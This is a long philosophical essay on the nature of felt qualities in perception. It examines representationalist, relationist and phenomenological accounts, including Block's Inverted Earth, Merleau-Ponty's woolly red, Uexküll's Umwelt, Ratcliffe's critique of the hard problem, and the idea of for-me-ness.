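To get from transparency to a theory of felt quality, representationalists appeal to cases in which nothing has the quality that a person seems to see. After a flashbulb goes off, someone may see a red spot in front of the photographer's face. There is no such spot, so its redness cannot explain her experience. But her experience may *represent* a red spot there, much as a false newspaper report can describe a fire that never happened. Representationalism comes in two main strengths:

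- *The identity claim.* The phenomenal character of an experience is its representational content, or a certain part of that content. Two experiences therefore have the same phenomenal character if and only if they have the same content of the relevant kind.
- *The weaker claim.* Any two experiences with the same content must have the same phenomenal character. This leaves open what phenomenal character is, and it allows experiences with different contents to feel alike.

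The phrase "of the relevant kind" matters because something can look the same to two people who take it for different things. A telescope probably looks much the same to an adult who recognizes it and a child who has never seen one, if they view it from the same angle. Tye concludes that felt quality depends on a basic layer of content that represents surfaces, edges, colours and shapes and requires no concept of a telescope. For the same reason, even if all and only purple things were poisonous, a plum would not look poisonous just because it looked purple.

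On Tye's account, then, the tomato could look the same to the seller and the buyer even though they have different plans for it. The identity claim equates felt quality with how the world is perceived to be, but the world in this sense consists of coloured surfaces at various distances and does not include prices or plans. So even if the claim is true, it covers only a small part of what a person's world contains.

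Content alone cannot explain felt quality either, because believing that a tomato is red is not enough to make it look red. Tye therefore adds that the information in an experience must be available to directly affect what its subject believes and wants. William Lycan gives more weight to the role an experience plays in the mind. Such additions let a representationalist distinguish seeing from believing or imagining, but they also make felt quality depend partly on this role, as well as on how the experience presents the world.

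A good argument for representationalism concerns how qualities combine. Seeing a blue triangle beside a red square is different from seeing a red triangle beside a blue square, although both experiences involve blue, red, a triangle and a square. A representationalist can say that the two experiences represent the colours as belonging to different shapes. As Byrne points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a sense-datum theorist can say something similar about inner objects. Philosophers who believe in qualia but not in sense-data have no such simple explanation, because on their view nothing triangular has the blue quality. They could posit a further quale for every combination, but they would still have to explain why an experience with the quale for a red square must also have the one for red.

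### Content that depends on surroundings

Representationalists still have to explain why an experience represents red and not green. Many answer that experiences represent the properties they track, roughly as the height of a column of mercury tracks temperature. Bain (2007), in *Color, Externalism, and Switch Cases*, gives a general formula: a type of experience represents red if, in the right circumstances, a person would have experiences of that type when, and because, something red was in view. Philosophers disagree about which circumstances are the right ones. On a view close to Block's, they are the ones that are statistically typical for that perceiver. On a view close to Dretske's, they are the ones for which the species' visual system evolved. On a view close to Tye's (2000), they are the ones in which nothing has interfered with the visual system.

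All these accounts make content depend on things outside the perceiver's body. Hilary Putnam argued for a similar view of thought. On his imaginary Twin Earth, the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. A person there could be internally the same as someone on Earth in every way that matters to thinking, yet the thoughts he expresses with the word "water" would be about the other liquid. If experiences get their content in a similar way, and felt quality is content, then two physically identical people in different surroundings could have experiences that feel different.

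Many people find this incredible, but Bain offers a reason to accept it. He imagines a species like ours except for slightly thicker corneas, which invert the colours of the light passing through them. Its members evolved among the same colours as we did, and they sort and name them just as we do. Norm, a human, and Len, a member of the other species, both look at a red cube. If what an experience represents depended only on what happens inside the perceiver, Len's experience would represent the cube as green, and at least one of the two would be wrong about its colour. But both are related to red things in exactly the same way, so there are no grounds for saying which one is wrong. Bain concludes that both experiences represent red, although Norm and Len are in different brain states. Because he also accepts the identity claim, he holds that the cube looks the same to both. Someone who believes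 in qualia can agree that both are right about the cube's colour but deny that it looks the same to them.

### The journey to Inverted Earth

In *Inverted Earth*, Block (1990) used this dependence on surroundings to argue against representationalism. In his story, everything on a planet called Inverted Earth has the complementary colour of its counterpart on Earth. The sky is yellow, grass is red and ripe tomatoes are green. The inhabitants' language sounds like English, but its colour words are swapped too, so they call a ripe tomato "red" and mean that it is green.

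A representationalist might object that colours cannot be swapped neatly, because the relations among them are not symmetrical. Block replies that it would be enough if there could be creatures much like us whose colour vision allowed the swap. The objection is also awkward for some representationalists. According to Gary Bartlett's *On the correct treatment of Inverted Earth*, Harman invented the planet in 1982 to illustrate the claim that surroundings help determine how colours look.

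Scientists drug a woman on Earth, put colour-inverting lenses in her eyes and change her skin pigments so that her own body won't startle her. They then take her to Inverted Earth, where she replaces her counterpart. When she wakes and looks at a green tomato, the lenses cancel the colour swap, so her visual system responds as it used to respond to red tomatoes, and she notices nothing unusual. A representationalist can accept all of this. On this view, her experience still represents the tomato as red and feels the same as before, though it is now inaccurate.

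She stays for fifty years. In a later version of the story, she knows where she is and decides to speak as the locals do. Block argues that her word "red" eventually comes to mean green. He compares her to someone who can recognize Margaret Thatcher and meets Thatcher's double on arrival. At first this person is mistaken in saying "That's Thatcher", but after enough years among people who use the name for the double, the sentence is about the double and is true. A representationalist can accept that the traveller's words and thoughts change in this way but deny that her visual experiences do.

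Fiona Macpherson has objected that this would leave the traveller wrong about her own mind. Looking at a tomato, she would say "it looks red" and mean that it looks green, though it still looks red to her. Bain replies that people's colour concepts get their content from their colour experiences, not from their neighbours' use of words. If her experiences still represent red, so does her concept, and she is right about how the tomato looks. He finds this plausible in any case, since people blind from birth do not seem able to learn from conversation the colour concepts that sighted people apply by looking.

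Block next claims that the content of the experiences also shifts. The traveller has had this type of experience in front of green things for decades, so it now represents green. Whether that follows depends on which circumstances determine content. If typical circumstances do, the content changes, because wearing the lenses has become typical for her. Dretske holds instead that the relevant circumstances are those in which human vision evolved, so the content never changes, however long she stays. His view has an odd consequence for Swampman, an exact replica of a human being that forms by accident when lightning strikes a log in a swamp. Swampman has no evolutionary history, so his inner states have no biological purpose and represent nothing. If felt quality is content of this sort, he also feels nothing, even though he is physically just like someone who does.

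Tye's appeal to circumstances without interference also implies that the content stays the same, because the lenses interfere with the traveller's eyes. Benbaji (2017), in *On the Asymmetry between Twin Earth and Inverted Earth*, supports the same verdict by comparing newcomers to the two planets. A newcomer to Twin Earth can see the local liquid well, but the lenses prevent a newcomer to Inverted Earth from seeing the colours of things, and Benbaji finds it implausible that she could come to see them merely by waiting. This seems the most natural reply to Block. White paper that looks pink through tinted glass would not come to look white after fifty years. A defender of Block could answer that the traveller, unlike the wearer of tinted glasses, has come to describe every colour correctly.

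Finally, Block claims that the felt quality has stayed the same throughout. If he is right about this and about the shift in content, the case looks like this:

| What she sees | Its actual colour | Colour her experience represents | Felt quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato on Earth, before the journey | Red | Red | As red things used to look to her |
| Tomato on Inverted Earth, on arrival | Green | Red | As red things used to look to her |
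| Tomato on Inverted Earth, after fifty years | Green | Green | As red things used to look to her |
| Grass on Inverted Earth, after fifty years | Red | Red | As green things used to look to her |

The top and third rows show the same quality with different contents, which the identity claim rules out but the weaker claim allows. In a teaching handout, *Inverted earth* (2009), Jeff Speaks therefore presents the case as a counterexample to the *converse* of the weaker claim, namely that experiences that feel the same must have the same content. But as Bartlett reports, Macpherson noticed that one can also compare the experience of the tomato on Earth with that of the grass on Inverted Earth. Both represent red, yet they feel different, so Block's story threatens the weaker claim too.

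It would also separate felt quality from the perceived world. After fifty years the traveller agrees with her neighbours about the colour of everything, and her experiences represent these colours correctly. But what red things are like for her would differ from what they were like when she lived on Earth. Papineau, in *Précis of The Metaphysics of Sensory Experience*, separates the two even more completely. He holds that conscious sensory experiences are intrinsic states of people, with no essential relation to any further object or property. He thinks these experiences consist entirely of their qualitative side, whereas Block thinks they have mental paint in addition to representing things.

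### Could the quality change unnoticed?

A representationalist who accepts the shift in content must say that the felt quality changes with it, so that tomatoes once looked red to the traveller and now look green. Lycan and Tye have both suggested why she would not notice the change. Whatever changed the content of her experiences would also change the content of her memories. She now remembers that tomatoes on Earth looked "red", meaning green, so she notices no difference.

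Block objects that this reply assumes what it is meant to prove, that the quality of a remembered experience depends on surroundings. Bain thinks the objection is unfair, because Block had asked how the traveller could be so wrong about her experiences if representationalism were true, and a representationalist may use representationalism to answer. That seems right, and we shouldn't trust her memory too much anyway. Dennett's coffee tasters cannot be sure whether their experiences have changed over six years, and her comparison covers fifty.

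The theory must also explain how the change happens. Block insists that people can notice a change in felt quality if it is large and fast enough, so Lycan proposes that this one is too slow to notice. But then there should be a day halfway through when the tomato looks neither clearly red nor clearly green. Tye could not see what colour it would look on that day, so he gave up the version of the theory on which content shifts. Bill Brewer suggests that colours might drain from the traveller's experience and leave greys. Bain thinks the tomato need not look any other colour, because it may be a borderline case of looking red to her, just as a man losing his hair is for a time a borderline case of being bald.

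Bartlett objects that this defence shows only that the traveller might miss a change in quality, not that one occurs. He also imagines a traveller called Kay, who has had surgery that lets her detect even very slow changes in what she sees. If her colours inverted, she would say so. Something in her body would have to cause the remark, and that bodily change could explain the new quality without reference to the colour of the local tomatoes. So a representationalist who believes in the shift must hold that nobody could possibly notice it, and its slowness does not guarantee that.

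Bartlett is right that these replies give no reason to believe that the quality changes. The case of Norm and Len provides some independent support for letting surroundings matter, but it does not help here. Bain's three accounts of content all imply that Norm's and Len's experiences represent the same colour, and two of them also imply that the content of the traveller's experiences never changes. A representationalist does better to deny the shift than to defend an undetectable inversion.

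### The object as part of the experience

Block and most of his opponents agree that someone could have exactly the same kind of experience whether or not there was a tomato in front of her. Relationists deny this. They start from *naive realism*, the view that in ordinary perception people are directly aware of the objects around them. According to John Campbell's 2002 book, when the buyer sees the tomato, it is part of her experience, and the phenomenal character of that experience consists of the tomato itself, some of its properties, and how it is arranged relative to her.

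This view is attractive partly because it explains how looking at a particular thing lets someone think about that thing. When the buyer thinks "that one", she means this tomato and not another just like it, because her experience contains this one. But Brian McLaughlin argues in *The Representational vs. the Relational View of Visual Experience* (2010) that Campbell fails to show that the relational view is better than the representational one.

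If the tomato supplies the quality, it is not obvious why the tomato looks different to different people. In 2009 Campbell added the perceiver's *standpoint*, making consciousness of an object a relation among a perceiver, an object and a standpoint. A standpoint includes the sense being used, the time and place, the perceiver's distance from the object and orientation towards it, and how the experience unfolds over time. The seller and the buyer see different sides of the tomato because their standpoints differ, and seeing a round tomato differs from feeling one because sight and touch are different senses.

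The colour-deficient buyer, though, could stand where the other buyer stood and look at the same tomato in the same light. William Fish deals with such cases by including peculiarities of the perceiver's visual system, and how the perceiver distributes attention, among the factors that help determine what an experience is like. Relationists can also use this account to respond to Block, who uses Carrasco's striped patches against both them and representationalists. They can attribute the change in how a patch looks to a change in the viewer's attention, since the patch itself stays the same.

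These additions create a difficulty, because how the tomato looks now depends partly on the perceiver's eyes and habits of attention. A philosopher who believes in qualia might say that Fish has accepted them under another name. Fish could reply that a window also affects a view without becoming part of the scenery, but he would still need to explain how a peculiarity of someone's eyes changes what red is like for her without adding a quality of its own. Tye complains that Campbell's later account leaves it unclear what phenomenal character is supposed to be.

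Illusions are harder to assign to a standpoint, because some of them affect everyone. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to people with good eyesight in good light. Brewer answers that the lines resemble, in ways that matter to vision, a pair of lines that really do differ in length and distance. But in the waterfall illusion, something seems to be moving and not moving at the same time, and there could be no real thing like that for it to resemble.

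Hallucination is the hardest test, because there may be no object at all. If the buyer hallucinates a tomato, her experience cannot contain one, so a relationist must say that its phenomenal character differs from that of seeing a tomato, even if she cannot tell the two apart. This is defensible, because two things can seem alike without being alike, as the wax tomato shows. But relationists sometimes argue that the two experiences must differ in character *because* only one of them has a tomato as a part. Tye points out that this does not follow, since the experiences could differ in that respect and still feel the same.

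Relationists also need to say what the hallucination is like. M. G. F. Martin and Fish hold that its character consists only in the subject's inability to distinguish it from really seeing a tomato. Critics reply that a dog hallucinating a bone cannot judge whether its experience is the same as, or different from, seeing a squirrel. In one clear sense, then, the dog cannot distinguish the two experiences, yet they surely feel different. Martin has tried to answer this objection.

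A relationist could instead say that hallucinations get their character from their representational content, which would explain why a hallucinated tomato looks red when nothing red is there. But the buyer's experience of a real tomato presumably also represents something red and round. The relationist must then explain why this content is enough to make the hallucinated tomato look red but isn't what makes the real one look red.

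## Qualia as abstractions from the lived world

Representationalists and relationists both place the tomato's redness out in the world, but the world they describe consists mostly of coloured surfaces at various distances. Phenomenologists think this description is already an abstraction from ordinary experience. Someone out shopping sees a stall with ripe fruit on it, a queue, and a seller who is about to speak to her. She can consider the red by itself only by disregarding almost everything else about the scene. On this view, isolated qualities are results of analysis, and philosophers are wrong to treat them as the materials that make up experience.

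### Motorcycles and woollen carpets

In *Being and Time* (1927), Martin Heidegger observed that people first hear a motorcycle, a creaking wagon or a woodpecker tapping, rather than noises whose source they then work out. Hearing a pure noise, he wrote, takes "a very artificial and complicated frame of mind". He concluded that people are already dealing with things, rather than starting from sensations and somehow getting from them to a world.

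Heidegger used "first" to describe what people notice, not simply what happens earliest in time, since the ear and brain must process a sound before anyone recognizes a motorcycle. He is right about what people notice in most everyday hearing. An unexplained thump in the night is a partial exception, though even that sounds as if it came from downstairs. But the motorcycle example does not show that the sound of a motorcycle has no felt quality. A motorcycle and a wagon sound different, and someone who knows engines may recognize a neighbour's motorcycle by its sound alone.

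Maurice Merleau-Ponty went further and argued that the quality itself depends on the thing that has it. In *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945), he considers a red patch on a carpet. Its colour depends on a shadow that lies across it and on the play of light, and a patch that was too small would not have a describable colour. He adds that this red would be different if it were not the "woolly red" of a carpet. Paint that looks different on a wall than it did on a small card is a rough everyday example.

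Merleau-Ponty thought people make two mistakes about qualities. They treat a quality as an element of consciousness, when it is something that appears to consciousness. They also assume that every quality is fully definite. A person may know a face well without noticing the colour of the eyes, and may see that a crystal is regular without counting its sides. Even the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion, he says, look neither equal nor unequal until someone isolates and compares them. In his view, psychologists who think otherwise read what they know about the objects back into the experience.

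Murata's *Colors in the Life-World* describes an experiment, also used by Merleau-Ponty, that supports the claim about context. One box is white inside and dimly lit, and another is black inside and brightly lit. With the right lighting, a viewer looking through a peephole sees the same dim grey space in both. When someone puts white paper into the black box and black paper into the white one, the viewer at once sees a black box in bright light and a white box in dim light, although the walls and lamps have not changed.

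The experiment counts against what Merleau-Ponty calls the constancy hypothesis, the idea that each small part of a scene always produces the same elementary sensation, whatever surrounds it. Someone who believes in qualia can give up that hypothesis and say that the paper changed the viewer's qualia. But the uniform grey was no more basic than what the viewer saw afterwards. It appeared only because a peephole had removed the clues people normally use to tell a surface from its lighting.

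### Husserl's sensory material

Husserl was closer to the defenders of qualia than Heidegger or Merleau-Ponty were. In *Ideas I* (1913), he distinguished the sensory material in a perception, which he called *hyle* (Greek for "matter"), from the act of taking this material in a certain way, which makes the experience a perception of something. Hyle is not about anything by itself, and the buyer does not perceive it. As she walks past the stall, her colour sensations vary with the light and angle, and through them she sees a tomato of one constant red.

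The distinction lets Husserl explain how an experience can change without any change in its sensory material. In *Intentionality and phenomenality*, Zahavi (2003) quotes an example from Husserl's earlier *Logical Investigations* in which someone enjoys some figures as ornament and then suddenly realizes that they are writing. Husserl says that the character of the act has changed, meaning the way the person takes the figures. He also rejected the idea that people's languages or cultural traditions alter their sensory material. On his account, even though the seller sees the tomato as stock and the buyer sees it as supper, they could have the same kind of hyle when they look at it from the same spot.

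Hyle resembles Peacocke's sensational properties, which do not represent anything, and C. I. Lewis's "given", which the mind interprets. But Husserl thought that people are aware of the tomato from the start, rather than of sensory material that they then interpret. In his view, they discover the hyle only by reflecting on how they perceive the tomato.

Sartre and Merleau-Ponty rejected Husserl's idea of hyle, or raw sensory material, altogether. If the red of a woollen carpet would be a different red on any other material, then there is no pure colour that stays the same however we interpret it. So phenomenologists disagree about whether analysing experience reveals a sensory ingredient that was already there or creates a new object of attention.

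Dennett's guitar string is a good test of this disagreement. A listener who has learned to pick out a higher note can hear it within a sound that once seemed plain to her. A follower of Husserl could say that the note was in her sensory material all along. Merleau-Ponty, who warned that concentrating on a detail may replace the original experience with a different one, could say that this has happened here. The string produced the higher note from the start, but that does not show whether her earlier experience contained it.

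### The same thing through changed appearances

The buyer sees only the front of the tomato, but it looks to her like a whole tomato, with a back that she would see if she turned it round. She also anticipates how it would feel and what she could do with it. Husserl called such anticipations the perception's *horizon*. They can be wrong. Husserl describes a ball that looks evenly red and round until its back turns out to be green and dented. The perceiver still takes it to be the same ball, but now sees that it differs from what she expected.

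Other people are also part of the horizon, since their possible views of a thing can affect how it appears to someone who does not share them. Ratcliffe, in *The Problem with the Problem of Consciousness* (2007), points out that a hammer appears as something to be used in a certain way, not as something to be used that way *by me*. He also quotes the psychiatrist Jan van den Berg, who noticed that when a person often shows visitors round the same town, it looks new to that person with each visitor.

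Husserl treated colour in a similar way in *Ideas II*, which *Common Sense* dates largely to 1912 to 1915. One of his examples is santonin, which doctors once gave for intestinal worms and which can make everything look yellowish. Husserl says the whole world seems to change colour to someone who has taken it, but the change is only apparent. A thing's actual colour is the one it shows in normal conditions to a body working normally. The other colours it shows are appearances of the same thing in altered conditions.

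Suppose someone takes santonin at breakfast. The tablecloth, the milk and her own hands all turn yellowish, though nobody has touched them. They keep their shapes and places, and her fingers find the milk jug where she sees it. The change resembles the effect of a coloured lamp, but the lighting has not changed, so she attributes it to her body. In Husserl's parallel case for touch, a surface feels different to a blistered finger, but the person can see, and feel with the other fingers, that the surface has not changed.

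The tablecloth can therefore look different and still be present as the same tablecloth. In this case the felt quality has changed, while the things on the table and what they are for have stayed much the same. That is awkward for anyone who thinks a quality is nothing more than a thing's place in someone's life. But the example also supports the phenomenologists, because she can recognize the yellow as a mere appearance only by relying on a world of lasting things.

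Murata questions the appeal to normal conditions. People buying clothes take them to the window because daylight is the usual standard for cloth. No one can settle the colour of the moon this way, because its normal conditions might be those of the night sky, a spaceship or its own surface, and it looks different in each. If different things have different colour standards, the yellow of the moon and the yellow of a lemon under a lamp are not simply comparable. Murata argues that treating every look as an appearance of one objective colour already idealizes what people see.

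### How colour came to seem inner

The *Crisis*, in which Husserl developed his idea of the lifeworld, also explains how qualities came to seem like contents of the mind. Galileo and his successors described nature mathematically. Shapes suited this treatment because a drawn line can stand for a perfectly straight one. Warmth and colour did not, so scientists measured them indirectly, using the length of a column of mercury to stand for warmth, for example. The method succeeded so well that people came to believe nature contained only what the method could measure. Colour as people see it then had no place in nature, so philosophers put it in the mind. Husserl objected that colours are, in a phrase Murata quotes, "properties of the bodies which are actually perceived through these properties".

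Murata tells a similar story about Newton, who let sunlight through a slit into a dark room, split it with a prism and recombined the parts. These experiments separated colour from the things and situations in which people ordinarily see it. They also led to the discovery of *metamerism*, in which two things look the same colour although they send different mixtures of light to the eye. A television screen shows a yellow lemon using tiny red and green points, whose light differs greatly from the light a real lemon reflects. Colour scientists and philosophers often use such matches to argue that colour is subjective.

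Murata replies that two objects with different structures can also appear to have the same shape from one side, and nobody concludes from this that shape is subjective. He also doesn't see why the red and green points should count as the real colour just because one sees them through a microscope. By that reasoning, tap water would only appear transparent, since a microscope reveals many things floating in it.

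Murata is right that metamerism alone does not put colour in the mind, but the comparison with shape is not perfect. Geometry explains why two objects look alike from one side, whereas two mixtures of light match partly because human eyes have only three types of colour receptor. Someone with a colour deficiency will accept matches that other people reject. So a perceiver's body helps to determine which colours appear, even if they appear on objects such as lemons. Murata thinks that a thing has both a visible aspect and an invisible, scientific one, and says that the relation between them is the core of the mind–body problem.

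### The worlds of ticks, crabs and foxes

Husserl's lifeworld is a human one. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll argued in *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (1934) that every animal has a world, its *Umwelt*, made up of what it can perceive and do. He imagined a meadow in which each animal is surrounded by a bubble containing only the features accessible to it. If we could step into one of these bubbles, many of the meadow's qualities would vanish.

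Uexküll's most famous example is the tick. The female has no eyes, but her skin is sensitive to light, which guides her to the tip of a branch. There she waits until she smells butyric acid, which the skin glands of all mammals give off, and then drops. If she lands on something warm, she feels for a spot with little hair and bores in. In experiments, ticks drank any liquid at the right temperature through an artificial membrane, so Uexküll inferred that they have no sense of taste. A dog's smell, its warmth and the feel of its skin are the only things about it that matter to the tick.

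Uexküll records only that butyric acid is biologically significant for the tick and that she responds to it. He explicitly declines to ask how it smells or tastes to her, though people often cite the tick to convey how strange another creature's experience might be.

In other examples, the object stays the same and its significance changes. Hermit crabs live in empty snail shells and often carry sea anemones on their shells for protection from squid. Uexküll describes how crabs in different states treated an anemone. A crab that had lost its anemones planted the new one on its shell. A crab that had also lost its shell tried, without success, to crawl inside the anemone, and a starved crab began to eat it. He says the anemone had a protective "tone" for the first crab, a dwelling tone for the second and a feeding tone for the third. A thing's tone is the significance it gets from what the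 animal is about to do with it.

He also describes an oak, which an old forester sees as so many cords of wood. A little girl sees a wicked face in its bulging bark and is terrified. For the fox, the roots are a roof over its den, but they lie outside the world of the owl, which shelters among the branches. A bark beetle finds food under the bark and lays its eggs there. An ichneumon wasp, hunting the beetle's larvae, drives its egg-laying tube into the wood as if into butter, so wood that is hard to others is soft to the wasp.

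| Example | Does its significance differ? | Does its felt quality differ? |
|---|---|---|
| The anemone, for a crab in three states | Yes, to judge by what the crab does | Unknown |
| The oak, for the forester and the girl | Yes | Perhaps not in colour, but only the girl sees a face |
| The oak, for the fox and the beetle | Yes | Probably, if both have experiences, because their senses differ |

So these examples are much stronger evidence of differences in significance than of differences in felt quality, though the two may be connected. In the later *A Theory of Meaning*, Uexküll imagines setting a curved glass bowl into a wall as a window, and then using it as a vase. The glass does not change, but its transparency matters most in the window and its curvature in the vase. A change of use can therefore direct attention to a different property, and Carrasco's experiments suggest that attention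 can alter how a thing looks.

Feiten (2022), in *Jakob von Uexküll's Concept of Umwelt*, explains why the examples leave the question of felt quality open. Uexküll used "Umwelt" in two senses. The first is the set of features that an animal's body can detect and act on, seen from outside, which biologists can investigate by experiment. The second is a stream of experience, seen from inside, about which Uexküll could only speculate. Tønnessen (2015), in *Uexküllian phenomenology*, builds on the assumption that all living things have a first-person perspective. The research on ticks does not depend on this large assumption, because a tick could have an Umwelt in the first sense even if there were nothing it is like to be a tick.

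Feiten also notes that Uexküll thought each person, like each animal, lives in a world that no one else can enter. Husserl's shared lifeworld fits the human examples better. The girl can point out the face in the bark to the forester, and he can teach her how to measure timber, because they are standing in front of the same tree and both know it.

### Ratcliffe's argument

Ratcliffe uses the idea of a shared world to attack what the philosopher David Chalmers calls the *hard problem* of consciousness, the problem of explaining why processes in the brain should feel like anything. According to Ratcliffe, the problem in its usual form is confused. His argument has three terms:

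- **A** is my perspective, or how things appear to me here and now, in contrast to how they appear to others.
- **B** is the shared world in which I take up that perspective.
- **C** is the world as science describes it.

The argument runs as follows:

1. The contrast between my perspective (A) and the shared world (B) is itself part of my experience.
2. Philosophers who pose the hard problem describe only my perspective (A), which they call qualia, raw feels or a subjective inner life.
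3. They then ask how it fits into the scientifically described world (C).
4. But the scientifically described world (C) takes aspects of the shared world (B) for granted.
5. So these philosophers abstract A from B, deny B, and try to insert A into C, which presupposes what they have denied.

Ratcliffe supports the opening premise with Sartre's recollection of being a subject in a laboratory experiment in Paris. The experimenter regarded the objects that appeared to Sartre as subjective. Sartre asks why the objects that appeared to the experimenter should count as objective, when they too appeared to someone. Ratcliffe adds that even here the two men's worlds are not wholly separate, because both take for granted that they are together in this laboratory on this day. Likewise, the buyer at the stall may wonder how the tomato looks to the man with the colour deficiency, but she takes for granted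 that he is at a market.

This is a good description of ordinary experience, but it leaves B ambiguous. Someone who dreams of a market may feel sure that she shares it with other people, though none of them exist. Her experience includes a *sense* of a shared world, but that world doesn't exist. Ratcliffe often means this sense when he speaks of B, but at other times he seems to mean the world itself.

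The second premise is true of some writers. Ratcliffe quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who illustrates consciousness with toothaches, redness, saltiness and middle C. Ratcliffe compares this to describing a cathedral by looking at a few tiles hanging off its roof. Pinker might answer that he was giving examples, not a complete description. The premise does not fit Harman or Tye, who describe redness as a feature of the things people see. Ratcliffe replies that such philosophers still leave out the sense of *belonging* to the world in which those things appear.

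He makes the same complaint about Dennett's heterophenomenology. A subject who describes her experience to a researcher will mention only what is peculiar to her, not the room, the researcher or the world that they both take for granted. This is probably true of most interviews. But a researcher could ask about these things, and some people describe what it is like when their surroundings no longer seem real.

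Chalmers treats the abilities to discriminate, categorize and react to things as "easy" problems, which science can explain by finding the right mechanisms. He reserves the hard problem for how experiences feel. Zahavi objects that this narrow description of experience concedes almost everything to reductionists. If a mindless machine could do all the perceiving and thinking, consciousness would consist of a few leftover qualia that make no difference to anything. Zahavi notes that Chalmers later moved towards the view that genuine thought about the world requires experience, which makes the easy problems harder to separate from the hard one.

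A richer description of experience still leaves the hard problem in place. If a sense of belonging to a shared world is part of what experience is like, we can ask why brain processes should give rise to that sense. Ratcliffe accepts something close to this when he says that the real problem is to reconcile the world as we find ourselves in it with the inanimate matter that science describes, and that nobody should assume in advance that the final answer will be scientific.

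Ratcliffe supports the fourth step by arguing that to accept any scientific theory, a person must be able to take some things to be real and others not. Her grasp of that difference cannot itself be a belief, because every belief about what is real depends on it. He thinks it comes from experience, in which things appear as *there*, in a world the perceiver belongs to. Science investigates what is real, so it takes this sense of reality for granted. He concludes that science cannot wholly explain consciousness.

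The conclusion does not follow, because a person who relies on an ability can still explain how it works. Vision scientists use their eyes to study eyes, and grammarians write about grammar in grammatical sentences. A psychiatrist can rely on her own sense of reality while she studies a patient whose sense of reality has changed. Ratcliffe allows that science can investigate some aspects of experience, but not the sense of reality. Yet he cites schizophrenia to show that this sense can weaken, and if an illness can weaken it, researchers can look for the causes.

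One can also doubt whether everyday life is the foundation of science. In *One Cognitive Style Among Others*, Schiemann develops the work of the sociologist Alfred Schütz, who distinguished the lifeworld from other domains of experience, such as dreams, religion and science, and gave it a privileged place among them. Schiemann argues that in modern societies the lifeworld is one domain among equals, limited to nonprofessional action on things within reach, and that experimental science has become independent of it and has as good a claim to describe reality.

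Schiemann may be right that the world of shopping and household chores has no special authority over physics. But a physicist in a laboratory sees instruments on a bench and discusses the readings with colleagues. Her work depends on a shared world in Ratcliffe's broader sense, even if she has left the lifeworld in Schiemann's. The particles she studies do not depend on that shared world, and many of them existed long before anyone did.

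This distinction also weakens the final step. A physicalist can accept the shared world in which people buy tomatoes and say that science describes that same world in other terms, since the tomato and its molecules are in the same place. Ratcliffe's charge of incoherence applies to someone who first removes from the world everything that people experience in it, and then has to put colours inside the head. Husserl thought that Galileo's followers had done this, and some philosophers still do, but a physicalist who never removed colours from the world has not made that mistake.

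### Whether an abstracted quality is real

Red may be real even if the phenomenologists are right that people only come across it as the red of something, in some light, amid other things. Shapes are real, although nobody comes across one without a size. In the *Logical Investigations*, Husserl distinguished two kinds of part. A *piece*, such as a table leg, can exist apart from the whole, but a *moment*, such as the colour of the table's surface, cannot. Both are real. A felt quality might likewise be a real moment of someone's experience of the world, although no one could have it by itself. Peirce seems to have held a similar view.

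Merleau-Ponty quotes a similar judgement from the Gestalt psychologist Kurt Koffka, who wrote that sensations are "certainly artificial products, but not arbitrary ones". Koffka thought they are the last parts we reach when we divide a natural whole analytically, and that studying them helps psychologists understand perception.

The phenomenological view counts most against theories on which people are first aware of bare qualities and then build a world out of them. C. I. Lewis's account of the given and his British contemporaries' sense-data theories come close to this. The view counts much less against Block's account of mental paint, because Block need not claim that a felt quality could occur alone.

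Merleau-Ponty might reply that a quality does not stay the same when separated from the thing that has it, because the red of the carpet is not a plain red with woolliness added. This is plausible for the carpet's exact look, but the carpet still looks more like a ripe tomato than like grass. The looks of the carpet and the tomato share a general quality, as Byrne's crimson and vermilion do, so someone who abstracts "red" from them has picked out a real resemblance.

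Saying that people arrive at a quality by abstraction also does not explain the quality. Both buyers at the stall see the tomato as supper, but it looks different to each of them. The tomato's meaning in their lives therefore does not determine how it looks, let alone explain why it looks any way at all. A phenomenologist can reply that the aim was to describe accurately what any explanation must account for, not to explain qualities.

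An accurate description can still affect where scientists look. Merleau-Ponty reports from the clinical research of his time that when the visual system is injured, all the colours fade first, then the spectrum shrinks to four colours, soon to two, and finally to a grey. The injuries do not delete one colour and spare the rest. If so, a scientist looking for a separate mechanism for each colour quale would be looking for the wrong thing. Colour deficiency seems to be a counterexample, since it affects only some distinctions. Merleau-Ponty answers that even a colour-blind person can distinguish red if the patch is large enough or stays in view long enough.

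## The subject's perspective as something other than a quality

The buyer's experience of the tomato's red is hers, whether she notices the color at once or has to abstract it from the scene at the stall. All her other experiences are hers too. Nagel refers to this constant element with the words "for the organism." Some philosophers take it to be a feature of all a person's experience. Others think a perspective is what a world appears within, and so is not a feature of anything in the world. Both groups deny that it is another quale alongside red and sour.

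### What lemon and mint have in common

Guillot's *I Me Mine* (2016) traces the current debate to two books. In the first, from 2001, Joseph Levine describes looking at a red diskette case. The reddishness of his experience was a way things were *for him*, whereas the redness of the case was not a way things were for the case. Levine called this feature of experience "subjectivity" and distinguished it from qualitative character. In the second book, from 2009, Uriah Kriegel adopted the distinction and renamed subjectivity "subjective character".

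Kriegel explains the division in terms of determinables, which are general properties, and determinates, which are more specific ways of having them. Scarlet, for example, is a determinate of red. Kriegel says that bluish-for-me, reddish-for-me and trumpetish-for-me are likewise determinates of being some way or other for me. An experience cannot be for someone without being some particular way for them, just as nothing can be red without being some particular red. If the model is right, subjective and qualitative character are an experience's phenomenal character described more and less generally, not two ingredients of the experience. A scarlet scarf, similarly, does not have redness plus a further ingredient that makes it scarlet. However, Kriegel also calls subjective and qualitative character "components", which suggests that they are separate ingredients.

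Zahavi and Kriegel, in *For-Me-Ness*, distinguish two claims:

- *The weak thesis.* Some conscious states have for-me-ness as an experienced part of their phenomenal character.
- *The strong thesis.* All conscious states do.

They defend the strong thesis. Thought insertion, in which patients report having thoughts that are not their own, is a problem only for the strong thesis, but many critics reject the weaker one too.

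Zahavi and Kriegel explain for-me-ness by comparing the taste of lemon with the smell of crushed mint. A person learns what the lemon and mint qualities are by attending to what differs between the two experiences, and what for-me-ness is by attending to what stays the same. It is not a third item beside the taste and the smell. Similarly, every experience lasts a while and has earlier and later stages, but a person doesn't hear or taste its duration alongside everything else.

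For-me-ness in this sense does not require a person to think about herself or have any idea of who she is. Zahavi and Kriegel therefore attribute it to every animal that has experiences. They also hold that no state could consist of for-me-ness alone. Reports of awareness without content call this claim into question.

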